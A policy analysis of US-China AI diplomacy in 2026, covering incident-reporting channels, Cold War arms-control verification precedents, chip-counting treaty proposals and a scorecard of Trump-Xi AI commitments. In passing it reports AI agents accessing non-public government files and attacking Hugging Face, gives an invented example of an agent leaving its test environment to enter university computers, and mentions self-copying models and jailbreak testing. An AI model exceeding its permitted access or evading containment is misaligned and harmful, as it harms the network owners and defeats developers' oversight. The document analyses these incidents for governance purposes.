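Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested rules for deciding when to escalate an AI incident. They arranged eight criteria of their own in a flowchart and used it to sort ten cases, most of them real, into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Three kinds of event lead straight to escalation even if nobody has been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and loss of control by the developer. The precedent is the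 World Health Organization's rule that countries must report certain diseases, including smallpox, however few the cases. The developer may detect the dangerous event but never see the damage, so a rule that requires confirmed harm might never apply.

The table applies four possible thresholds to the two 2026 incidents described below, as if each had crossed between the United States and China.

| Threshold | Australian government files | Hugging Face |
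|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | Doubtful |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (in California's AI law SB 53) | No | No |
| Loss of control by the developer (Gomez and colleagues) | Probably | Yes |

A low threshold catches more incidents but could overwhelm the recipients with trivial reports. Gomez and colleagues also group incidents that share a cause, so that several small ones can count as a large one. Two rivals could similarly send urgent notices for the short list of dangerous events and a monthly summary of near misses and patterns.

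The framework also has gaps. It escalated five of the ten cases and raised an alert on two, but discarded the rest, including an alleged plot to use ricin and a case of military AI targeting. It discarded the military case because it follows existing legal exclusions. That omission would be serious for two nuclear powers, whose armed forces would need a separate rule.

The **time limit** has to cover two steps, the company's report to its government and that government's notice to the other state. The World Health Organization gives states 48 hours to assess a health event and another 24 to report it. California usually gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. For rival states, 24 hours for each step would be demanding but possible, provided that the first notice can be incomplete. The time limit can start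 only when the company discovers the incident, so companies should also have a duty to look for incidents.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government can yet rely on developers to tell it about AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. They add that the government's main testing centre, CAISI, has about $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British equivalent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends dedicated reporting channels between Chinese developers and the authorities. It also suggests that companies renting out computing power could watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission, which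 would give governments a second source if the developer notices nothing.

**Named recipients** are hard to choose because, the Asia Society finds, expertise and authority are split in both governments. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department supported by CAISI on one side, and the Foreign Ministry working with the internet regulator on the other. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with a military officer as deputy director, and a CAISI official could fill the same role for AI. The recipients also need a rule for when to alert their leaders quickly, since most incidents don't warrant it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly.

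The **minimum content** of an incident notice should fit on a page. An invented example might read: "On 3 March an American company found that one of its AI agents had left its test environment and entered computers at two Chinese universities. The company has stopped the agent, but we don't yet know whether copies remain. No government agency ordered this activity. Please check the two networks and reply to the duty officer. We will send an update within 24 hours." The notice gives the time, the place, what the sender doesn't know and what the recipient should do. It leaves out the method of entry, which could help someone repeat the intrusion.

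The recipient will care most about the sentence on government agencies, which it can't check. Elmgren and Koh exclude attribution from their channel, but a government could still make a statement about its own conduct. The recipient would have little reason to believe that statement in a first notice, but more reason to believe it in a fifth if the first four had proved accurate.

Finally, the sender needs **protection from having the notice treated as an admission**. International rules on air accidents separate investigation from blame. CircleID's *SAFE for whom*, by a pilot, describes the American system for confidential reports, which protected his identity and gave him limited immunity for an inadvertent violation if he reported it promptly. A proposal for a similar exchange among AI developers follows the same logic. Governments could agree that a notice is neither an apology nor an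 acceptance of liability, and that neither side will publish it or cite it in sanctions. Such an agreement would have removed much of the argument over the EP-3 letter. The protection should cover only what the notice discloses. If investigators later find that a government ordered the intrusion or hid what it knew, the other side must be free to respond.

### Two incidents between summits

OpenAI's agents were involved in both incidents in the table. Neither incident involved the Chinese government, but their dates are useful for testing what scheduled summits can do.

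| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent reaches non-public Australian government files |
| 11–13 July | AI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 10 September | The Australian government learns of the June incident |
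| 24 September | Trump and Xi meet in Washington |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

Australia waited 84 days to be told about the incident. That includes the time OpenAI took to discover what had happened and the time it took to report it. The two delays need different remedies, because a deadline for notices shortens only the second. If the company didn't know about the incident, the US government had nothing to pass on, however good the line between the capitals was.

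If the files had been Chinese and the news had waited for the leaders' meeting, Beijing would have learned of the intrusion 98 days after it happened, later than Australia did. Beijing might also have found the intrusion itself in July, two months before the meeting, and mistaken it for American espionage.

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, which took nine days from the start of the attack. If each step in passing on the notice had taken 24 hours, a foreign government would have learned the source by 22 July, eleven days after the attack began. A channel that also carried questions would have helped sooner. On 16 July the victim's government could have asked whether the agents belonged to anyone in the United States, and Washington could have truthfully replied that it did not know and was asking the companies. That reply would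 have offered little reassurance, but more than silence, and the question would have given Washington a reason to press the laboratories four days before OpenAI identified its agents.

An emergency call between the presidents would have added little in either case. They would have had no facts about the Hugging Face incident to discuss until 20 July, and by then it was under control.

The leaders could have used the summits to prepare for incidents and to review them. In May they could have told their governments to name contact points and ask companies for prompt reports, although Trump would have needed Congress to make reporting compulsory. In September they could have reviewed both cases, since the Australian government had known for two weeks, and asked whether a Chinese victim would have been told any sooner. Ng reported that they expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December,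 when each could ask how long the other's duty officer had taken to answer a test message.

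## Making leaders' promises verifiable

A government can easily check a rival's promise to answer test messages, because it can send one and time the reply. The United States and China can hardly check the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Neither country lets foreigners examine the software in its nuclear command system, and even if one did, an engineer could change that software the day after an inspection.

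### What an unverified pledge can do

Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Before the Woodside summit a year earlier, press reports said that Washington wanted an agreement to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command, but Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* found that China was not yet willing to commit. Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary of the Lima meeting echoed the American one, so neither side can easily claim that it agreed to something else.

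The pledge has some value even though nobody can verify it. An officer in either country who opposes automating a launch can quote his own president's pledge. Each government can also ask at the next meeting which of the other's rules carry out the pledge. The United States could point to its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. If China produced a similar document, the two sides could compare definitions without revealing how their command systems work.

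The pledge can't show how much a machine influences the person who decides. Suppose an AI warning system reports incoming missiles and recommends retaliation, and a president with four minutes left approves it. A human made the decision, so his government kept the pledge, although software supplied nearly everything he knew. The pledge also doesn't reassure military planners who fear an automated launch, because it gives them no evidence that the other side has ruled one out. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* adds that the statement isn't binding, that the governments would still have to define autonomy, and that the other nuclear states have not joined. The military understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 is weaker in form because, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, no written statement from the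 talks included it.

The new AI dialogue and incident channel also lack verification and enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) therefore suggests judging them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. By that standard, the Lima statement is a modest success. Leaders need verification for a restraint that their country would regret if the rival cheated, such as a limit on how large a model its companies may train.

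### Missiles, inspectors and neutron counts

Reagan and Gorbachev had to accept foreign inspectors in principle before experts could write rules for them. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place". The Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting, according to the National Security Archive (2019). That August the Americans scaled back their own proposal, partly because intelligence agencies and weapons companies had begun to think about having Soviet inspectors in American factories. The final treaty allowed inspectors to visit only listed sites.

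The experts' work began with each government giving the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, correct as of 1 November 1987. Each had to update its list every six months. In the summer of 1988 inspectors visited the sites to check the lists. They later watched missiles being destroyed and returned to closed bases to confirm that nobody had reopened them.

Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Up to thirty Americans lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to thirty Soviets lived outside one at Magna in Utah. Both groups checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

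The banned SS-20 missile was hard to tell from the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts solved this with a neutron detector. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could identify the missile without opening its container or learning how the warhead worked.

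The two countries destroyed the following numbers of missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

| | Intermediate-range | Shorter-range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |
| Both | 1,566 | 1,126 | 2,692 |

The missiles the Soviet Union gave up under the INF Treaty included 239 new SS-23s. The Soviets said these could fly only 400 kilometres, which would have put them outside the treaty. Soviet officers resented losing them. Gorbachev himself had to decide whether to include them, since no inspection team could have settled that.

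The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty entered into force. Russia later developed a cruise missile that violated the treaty and, Kieninger writes, began deploying it in 2017. The United States withdrew in August 2019. By then neither side could send inspectors, so the governments argued about the missile's range on the basis of secret intelligence. Inspections under an AI agreement should last as long as the limits they check.

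### Two nuclear tests in 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment tested measuring instruments. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT, but the Reagan administration said it couldn't measure Soviet tests well enough to know whether Moscow complied. Seismologists estimated an explosion's size from the waves it sent through the earth. The same explosion makes stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others, so their estimates could be well off unless they knew the local geology.

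American officials preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and electrical pulses measured how fast the cable got shorter. A bigger explosion crushed the cable faster. The method was more direct, but it required foreigners to work a few metres from a nuclear device.

At the Washington summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to design an experiment at each other's nuclear test sites. Scientists visited both sites in January, and Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the detailed plan at the Moscow summit in May. On 17 August 1988 the United States exploded a device in Nevada while Soviet scientists measured it, and on 14 September the Soviets did the same for American scientists at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Each government gave the other data on five earlier explosions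 so that seismologists could correct for the effect of the local rock on their measurements.

Leaders decided to let the other side's scientists in. Scientists then worked out where to drill, which equipment could cross the border and how to keep the instruments from recording the bomb's design. The experience helped negotiators write new verification rules, which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990. The treaty came into force that December, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it.

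Many seismologists thought their method was already good enough, and some suspected that the administration demanded better verification to delay a complete test ban. A government could stall on AI in this way by insisting on a method that no one has invented. Joint trials make this harder, because an official who claims that something can't be measured has to explain the results of both teams that measured it.

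Scientists can also start work on verification before their governments do. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic instruments near Semipalatinsk. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a comparable unofficial effort on AI by researchers from China and several Western countries. It draws on past cooperation to explore what the two governments could check together.

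### The Standing Consultative Commission

Somebody has to interpret the evidence that inspectors and satellites produce. For the ABM Treaty and SALT I, the Standing Consultative Commission did this. It was the joint body that kept meeting through the long gap between summits after 1979. The two governments set it up in December 1972. Each appointed a commissioner with a small staff, and the two sides met in private in Geneva at least twice a year.

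Nixon and Brezhnev had made the commission's work possible by agreeing that neither country would interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The commission's officials wrote procedures for dismantling launchers and dealt with complaints. For example, the Soviets objected to covers that American crews had put over missile silos during construction, because the covers blocked the view of Soviet satellites. The Americans eventually stopped using them. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling some old launchers, and then caught up.

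The commission did much worse with a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed large warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviets claimed that this one tracked objects in space, and years of meetings changed nothing. In 1989, under Gorbachev, they admitted that it broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. Officials who can clear up a misunderstanding or a delay still can't make their own leaders admit a deliberate violation. If a case like Krasnoyarsk remains unresolved after a fixed number of commission meetings, perhaps two, it should go onto the next summit's agenda.

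| | What leaders decided | What experts did |
|---|---|---|
| INF inspections | To admit foreign inspectors and include the SS-23 | Compiled data, wrote inspection rules, built detectors |
| Joint Verification Experiment | To let rival scientists measure a nuclear test | Chose instruments, drilled holes, compared results |
| Standing Consultative Commission | To leave each other's satellites alone | Wrote dismantling procedures, handled complaints |

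### What inspectors could check for AI

Nuclear arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained people on both sides can confirm, but Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable way to detect in advance what harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to read models' internal workings, but experts do not agree on what the results prove. Hardware is closer to the nuclear case because AI chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and inspectors can count them.

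| Subject of the promise | What the other side would observe | Secrets at risk | How a government might cheat | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of advanced chips | Buildings, power supply, sales records, the chips themselves | Military sites, companies' customers | Smuggling, many small sites, disguised buildings | Good for the largest sites, poor for small ones |
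| Large training runs | How much computation the chips do and for what purpose | Model designs, training data, users' data | Hidden chips, a run split into parts, false labels | Needs inspectors on site; remote methods are immature |
| Safety tests before release | Which tests developers ran, on which model, with what results | Test prompts, dangerous knowledge, model weights | Testing one model and releasing another | Tests exist, but no agreed standard |
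| Incident reports | Notices, compared with what the recipient found by itself | Software flaws, intelligence sources | Silence, delay, vague wording | Messages could start now; nobody can prove they are complete |

The most detailed plan for counting chips is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They measure clusters in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and training in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. In their calculations, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so *N* chips need *F* ÷ (*N* × 10^15) seconds for a training run of *F* operations. The table uses 10^24 operations, the most their treaty would allow. Some 2025 models already exceeded this limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times as much.

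| Chips in one cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for finding such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly match the danger, since a small cluster takes longer both to find and to reach the limit. Satellites can see a site with more than 10,000 chips. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s use 7 megawatts, excluding cooling. Sixteen chips use about 11 kilowatts and could fit in an office. Scher and colleagues would look for such clusters through sales records, interviews, rewards for owners who declare them, and undercover operations against smugglers. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. That range is too wide for either government to rely on sales records alone.

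Knowing where the chips are doesn't show how they are being used, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one to answer users' questions. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell the difference. They hope engineers will eventually build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, which would report the type of work without exposing its content, much as the neutron detector identified a missile without revealing its warhead. Existing chips lack such monitors. Their owners could refuse to install tracking software, and a determined government could probably defeat it.

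A limit on training also becomes less strict as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve as much as one of 27 × 10^24 does today. They would ban some research for this reason, but satellites cannot detect research, so they suggest interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and checks that permitted runs use only approved methods.

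Safety tests pose a different problem, because a model may pass them and still be dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. They often succeeded, but nobody got harmful answers to all ten test requests. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Two governments could therefore gain something by verifying that a developer ran an agreed test, but the result would be a poor guide to what millions of users will find.

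To protect secrets during tests, Scher and colleagues sensibly propose that an international body test models in its own or other monitored facilities. Each government could see which tests the body had run and a summary of the results, but it could not access its rival's models. The plan requires staff whom both countries trust and enough computing power to run the tests. Lee and Hedlin doubt that any American agency has the computers it needs even for domestic tests. If CAISI tested all 59 notable models that American developers released in 2025, its annual budget would come to roughly $250,000 per model.

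Incident reports are the easiest place to begin, and a simple calculation would help show whether the other side is hiding incidents. Suppose, as an invented example, that China reports 12 incidents affecting American networks in a year. American defenders independently find 10, of which China had reported 8. If the incidents that China reports are no easier to detect than the rest, China has reported about 80 per cent of them, and the true total is about 12 ÷ 0.8, or 15. In practice a government would be most likely to hide incidents that the victim hadn't noticed, so the true total could be much higher. A high percentage therefore wouldn't prove that a government was reporting honestly, though the method can still expose one that reports almost nothing.

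### A treaty in stages

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably lead to human extinction. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips into a supervised facility. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join. Because neither government would sign such a treaty today, an appendix outlines steps that might lead them to it. Scher and colleagues call these steps hypothetical and do not recommend them.

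1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Their governments start to track chips, publish limited data and fund research on verification.
2. Senior officials get secure channels. Once a year each side gives the other a confidential account of its most consequential AI systems, with the location and capacity of its data centres, and it announces very large training runs beforehand.
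3. The two governments negotiate the limits and test methods of checking how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the pause to work on the safety and political problems of superintelligence.
6. They apply the solutions and build it under joint safeguards.

The early steps would be useful even to governments that reject the rest. A country that never wants a ban might still want to know where its rival's largest data centres are. However, the opening promise on cyberattacks, like the Lima statement, would be hard to verify. Victims often can't prove who attacked them, let alone whether an AI system chose the target. Scher and colleagues also describe the Lima statement as an agreement that restricts AI control of nuclear weapons, which overstates the force of a single sentence in two readouts.

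The jump from the second stage to the third is the weakest part of the plan. A state gives up little by telling a rival about its data centres, but stopping the development of more capable AI could cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars and would end the American lead. Scher and colleagues believe leaders would agree to stop if they understood the danger, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify it. A leader who puts the chance at 1 per cent, or expects the rival to cheat, could take part in the first two stages in good faith and then refuse the third.

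Critics also worry that a government tracking chips and questioning researchers could use the same tools against its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, a handful of people in one company might control superintelligence, which would be worse. They may be right about superintelligence, but the surveillance would start years before anyone knew whether it was possible.

The plan also leaves little time to respond if a government expels the inspectors. With 100,000 chips, that government could finish a training run a hundred times the limit in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on the other members to detect the violation and stop it, by force if necessary. But a threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, and carrying it out could start the war that the treaty's supporters fear.

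### How the limits would end

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it can end. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, ozone and climate, and found that none specified conditions that would show its purpose was complete and end it. Their exit clauses are mainly for countries that want to leave early. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a cap on training computation, and asks what should allow them to raise it.

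Finke judges possible conditions by four standards. A condition should track the real level of risk, which he calls accuracy. Signatories should be able to tell when they have met it, it should leave them some freedom to act, and earlier treaties should offer a precedent. He ranks accuracy first and freedom second. These are some of his ratings:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom to act | Precedent |
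|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke recommends limits that would apply for five years while a new organisation wrote the conditions for relaxing them. If the signatories then couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or end the treaty. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a leading AI data centre, and he wanted signatories to have time to respond if an outsider started one. The MIRI draft would require twelve months' notice, and the departing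 country would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

Finke's approach gives leaders a reason to sign before they agree on what safe AI would look like. But he could not rate his preferred option on accuracy, the standard he considers most important, because nobody has written the conditions yet. A government that regretted signing could also reject every proposed condition, wait for the five years to run out and then refuse an extension. Finke warns that companies could spend the final months preparing for a burst of training. Regular summits would help a little, since leaders could demand draft conditions after two years instead of finding out in the fifth year that none exist.

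The two papers' exit clauses also reflect different views of enforcement. Finke assumes that mainly reputation keeps a great power in the treaty, so he makes leaving fairly easy. Scher and colleagues at MIRI make leaving almost pointless because they think no country can be allowed to build superintelligence. A Chinese or American president would probably reject the MIRI terms, given that the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice and kept all its weapons.

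### An illustration in four summits

The following sequence is an illustration, not a forecast or an existing proposal. It is far less ambitious than what either paper proposes, because it places no limits on what companies may build. It aims to verify one promise, that before releasing their most powerful models, developers will test whether the models can help with biological weapons. The summits are six months apart.

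| Summit | Decision for the leaders | Experts' work before the next summit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration | Make the promise in identical words, and order agencies to share data on it | Define "most powerful"; agree on a form for the data |
| 2. Data exchange | Approve the release of a confidential list of civilian data centres with over 10,000 chips, and of the dates and types of tests | Compare the lists with satellite images; report gaps |
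| 3. Joint trial | Let the other side's experts enter one named data centre and watch one test | Count the chips; run the same test on the same openly available model; compare results |
| 4. Routine checks | Accept a yearly number of visits, a standing commission and terms for leaving | Make the visits; bring unresolved disputes to the next summit |

The leaders have to accept at the first summit that others will verify their promises. If a president only wants publicity, his officials should say so before they spend six months on a data form. The American president would also need either a law from Congress requiring tests or written promises from the companies.

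The second decision is more sensitive because a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Satellites can already find most sites of this size, so each side would mainly learn whether the other is honest. If China's list left out a large site that American analysts had photographed, the leaders should repeat this stage and postpone the trial.

The trial follows the example of 1988. Each team would use its own equipment to test the same openly available model, so neither would reveal its best system. The visitors would count chips but not connect anything to them. If the two teams got very different results, they would have found a fault in the test before either government relied on it.

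At the fourth summit the leaders decide how many site visits to allow. Suppose China lists 40 sites, 4 of which hold many more chips than it declared, and American inspectors choose 6 at random each year. The chance that they miss all four in a given year is (36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 × 31) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35), or about 51 per cent. Their chance of catching the deception would therefore be 49 per cent in the first year and 87 per cent within three. A government that wanted to cheat would do better to put the extra chips in an unlisted building, and the other side would need satellites, electricity records and an informant to find it.

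## The US-China leader meetings of 2026 and what they produced

In the illustration above, the leaders let each other's experts into a data centre at their third summit. Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen on 19 November, but by 4 December it was still not publicly known who would answer if one government tried to warn the other about an AI incident. The comparison is a little unfair, because the two governments began with almost nothing after one bad session in Geneva in 2024 and two years of official silence. They now have a named dialogue, a promised incident channel and an understanding about military AI. It is harder to tell how much substance each has, partly because the two governments have given different accounts of what they agreed.

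### Beijing, May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the trip lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm sales until 2028, and two new institutions, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The fact sheet does not mention AI.

The AI outcome is known from other statements, first by Bessent and then by Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who confirmed it on 19 May. English reports of Guo's statement differ. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reports that the leaders "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its website, reports that they agreed to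 "hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", wording that could describe a single conversation.

Bessent rated the AI talks more highly than the fact sheet suggests, ranking the coming discussions of "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside trade and investment, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. But the White House had already named the trade and investment boards and given them tasks, while the AI talks had no name or tasks. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, described the new channels as an "uncertain promise".

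The leaders made more progress on scheduling further meetings. At the state dinner on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to visit the White House on 24 September. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), CSIS expected four meetings in the year and suspected that Xi wanted the trade war truce mainly to gain time and room for manoeuvre.

### Washington, September

In July, Reuters' sources expected a first session of the AI talks in September under Bessent but could not give a date, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Triolo, the consultant, doubted that a first meeting would solve any major problem but thought the two sides might agree on some basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

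Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during a day of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Zhang devoted one sentence to the AI discussion. No public account shows whether the officials got as far as defining a frontier model.

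The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on the night of 25 September. Hours earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, had written that the presidents finished without a formal AI agreement. Strictly speaking they were still right the next morning, since each government had issued its own statement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists two AI items in the American one:

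- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November;
- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

The Chinese statement was one page long and light on detail, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the two governments agreed on these main points. Neither government made AI the main topic. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singapore newspaper, counted eight points of agreement and led with a promise to build "constructive strategic stability", Xi's phrase for a rivalry that both sides keep within limits.

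The two governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump told reporters that "artificial" means fake, and that the technology is not fake. When a journalist asked about the change on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, but kept saying "artificial intelligence". Xi also kept using that term in Shenzhen.

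This may be only a courtesy to Trump, but it could cause trouble in the incident channel because many specialists reserve "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has built. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that an ordinary AI agent falls outside a channel for "SI incidents". A shared definition would prevent this, whichever name the two sides used.

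### Shenzhen, November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, but VOA noted that he did not say whether it was working.

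Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, by Ng's account. They then had an unplanned lunch that kept Putin waiting for a three-way meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

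The American government had not published its own account by the next day, so the American version comes from remarks to journalists. Trump said that having safety measures, at least on a minimal basis, was positive. When asked what minimal measures would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Putin said all three leaders broadly agreed on paying attention to security threats from AI. The three issued a joint statement that covered nuclear risk reduction, among other subjects, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) does not list AI among them.

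Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview on 20 November. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quoted three descriptions from him that differ in meaning. The table applies these descriptions and Xi's sentence to three hypothetical cases.

| Wording | An automatic gun destroys an incoming missile | An officer approves 300 computer-chosen targets in five minutes | Software launches an air campaign by itself |
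|---|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" (Bessent) | Breach, read strictly | Kept | Breach |
| No autonomy for "major military actions" (Bessent) | Probably kept | Unclear | Breach |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human (Bessent) | Probably kept | Kept | Breach |
| AI "always remains under human control" (Xi) | Unclear | Unclear | Breach |

Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, so Bessent is unlikely to have meant his first version literally. The last case, handing a whole campaign to a computer, is the only one that all four wordings clearly forbid, and few generals would want to do that anyway. None of the wordings clearly rules out the second case, which is much closer to what armed forces might do under pressure.

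### Miami, December

As of 4 December, the G20 summit was due to take place on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf club near Miami. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi are expected to meet there one-on-one, for the fourth time since May.

About nineteen weeks separated the Beijing and Washington meetings, and eight separated Washington from Shenzhen. Officials will have had less than four weeks after Shenzhen to prepare for Miami. When the two governments listed their coming meetings in September, they named only Shenzhen and Miami. Meetings were so frequent in 2026 largely because each country happened to be hosting a large gathering, which will not be the case in 2027.

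### Scoring the commitments

The table scores the five AI commitments on five questions. A commitment is specific if an outsider could tell whether a government had kept it. It has an owner if both governments have publicly named the person or office responsible. The last question is whether a government, armed force or company handled some AI risk differently because of the commitment, not counting further talks.

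| Commitment | Specific? | Owner? | Date? | Evidence it operates? | Conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Partly: a subject, but no published agenda | Partly: Bessent and He lead in practice | Partly: only one session | Partly: the New York talks | No public evidence |
| Session due by November | Yes | Partly: the same two men | Yes | No public evidence | No public evidence |
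| Incident channel | Partly: a purpose, but no threshold | No | No | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Exchanges on testing before release | Partly: a subject, but no method | No | No | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Human control of major military decisions | No | No | No | No public evidence | No public evidence |

Whether the dialogue has met depends on whether the New York talks count. The White House announced the "next" meeting for November, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also refers to a "next exchange". Both phrases imply an earlier meeting, and the Chinese commerce ministry's description fits this. But Bessent and He held the New York talks five days before the White House named the dialogue, and they also had to deal with tariffs and minerals that day. It seems fair to say that the dialogue has partly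 met.

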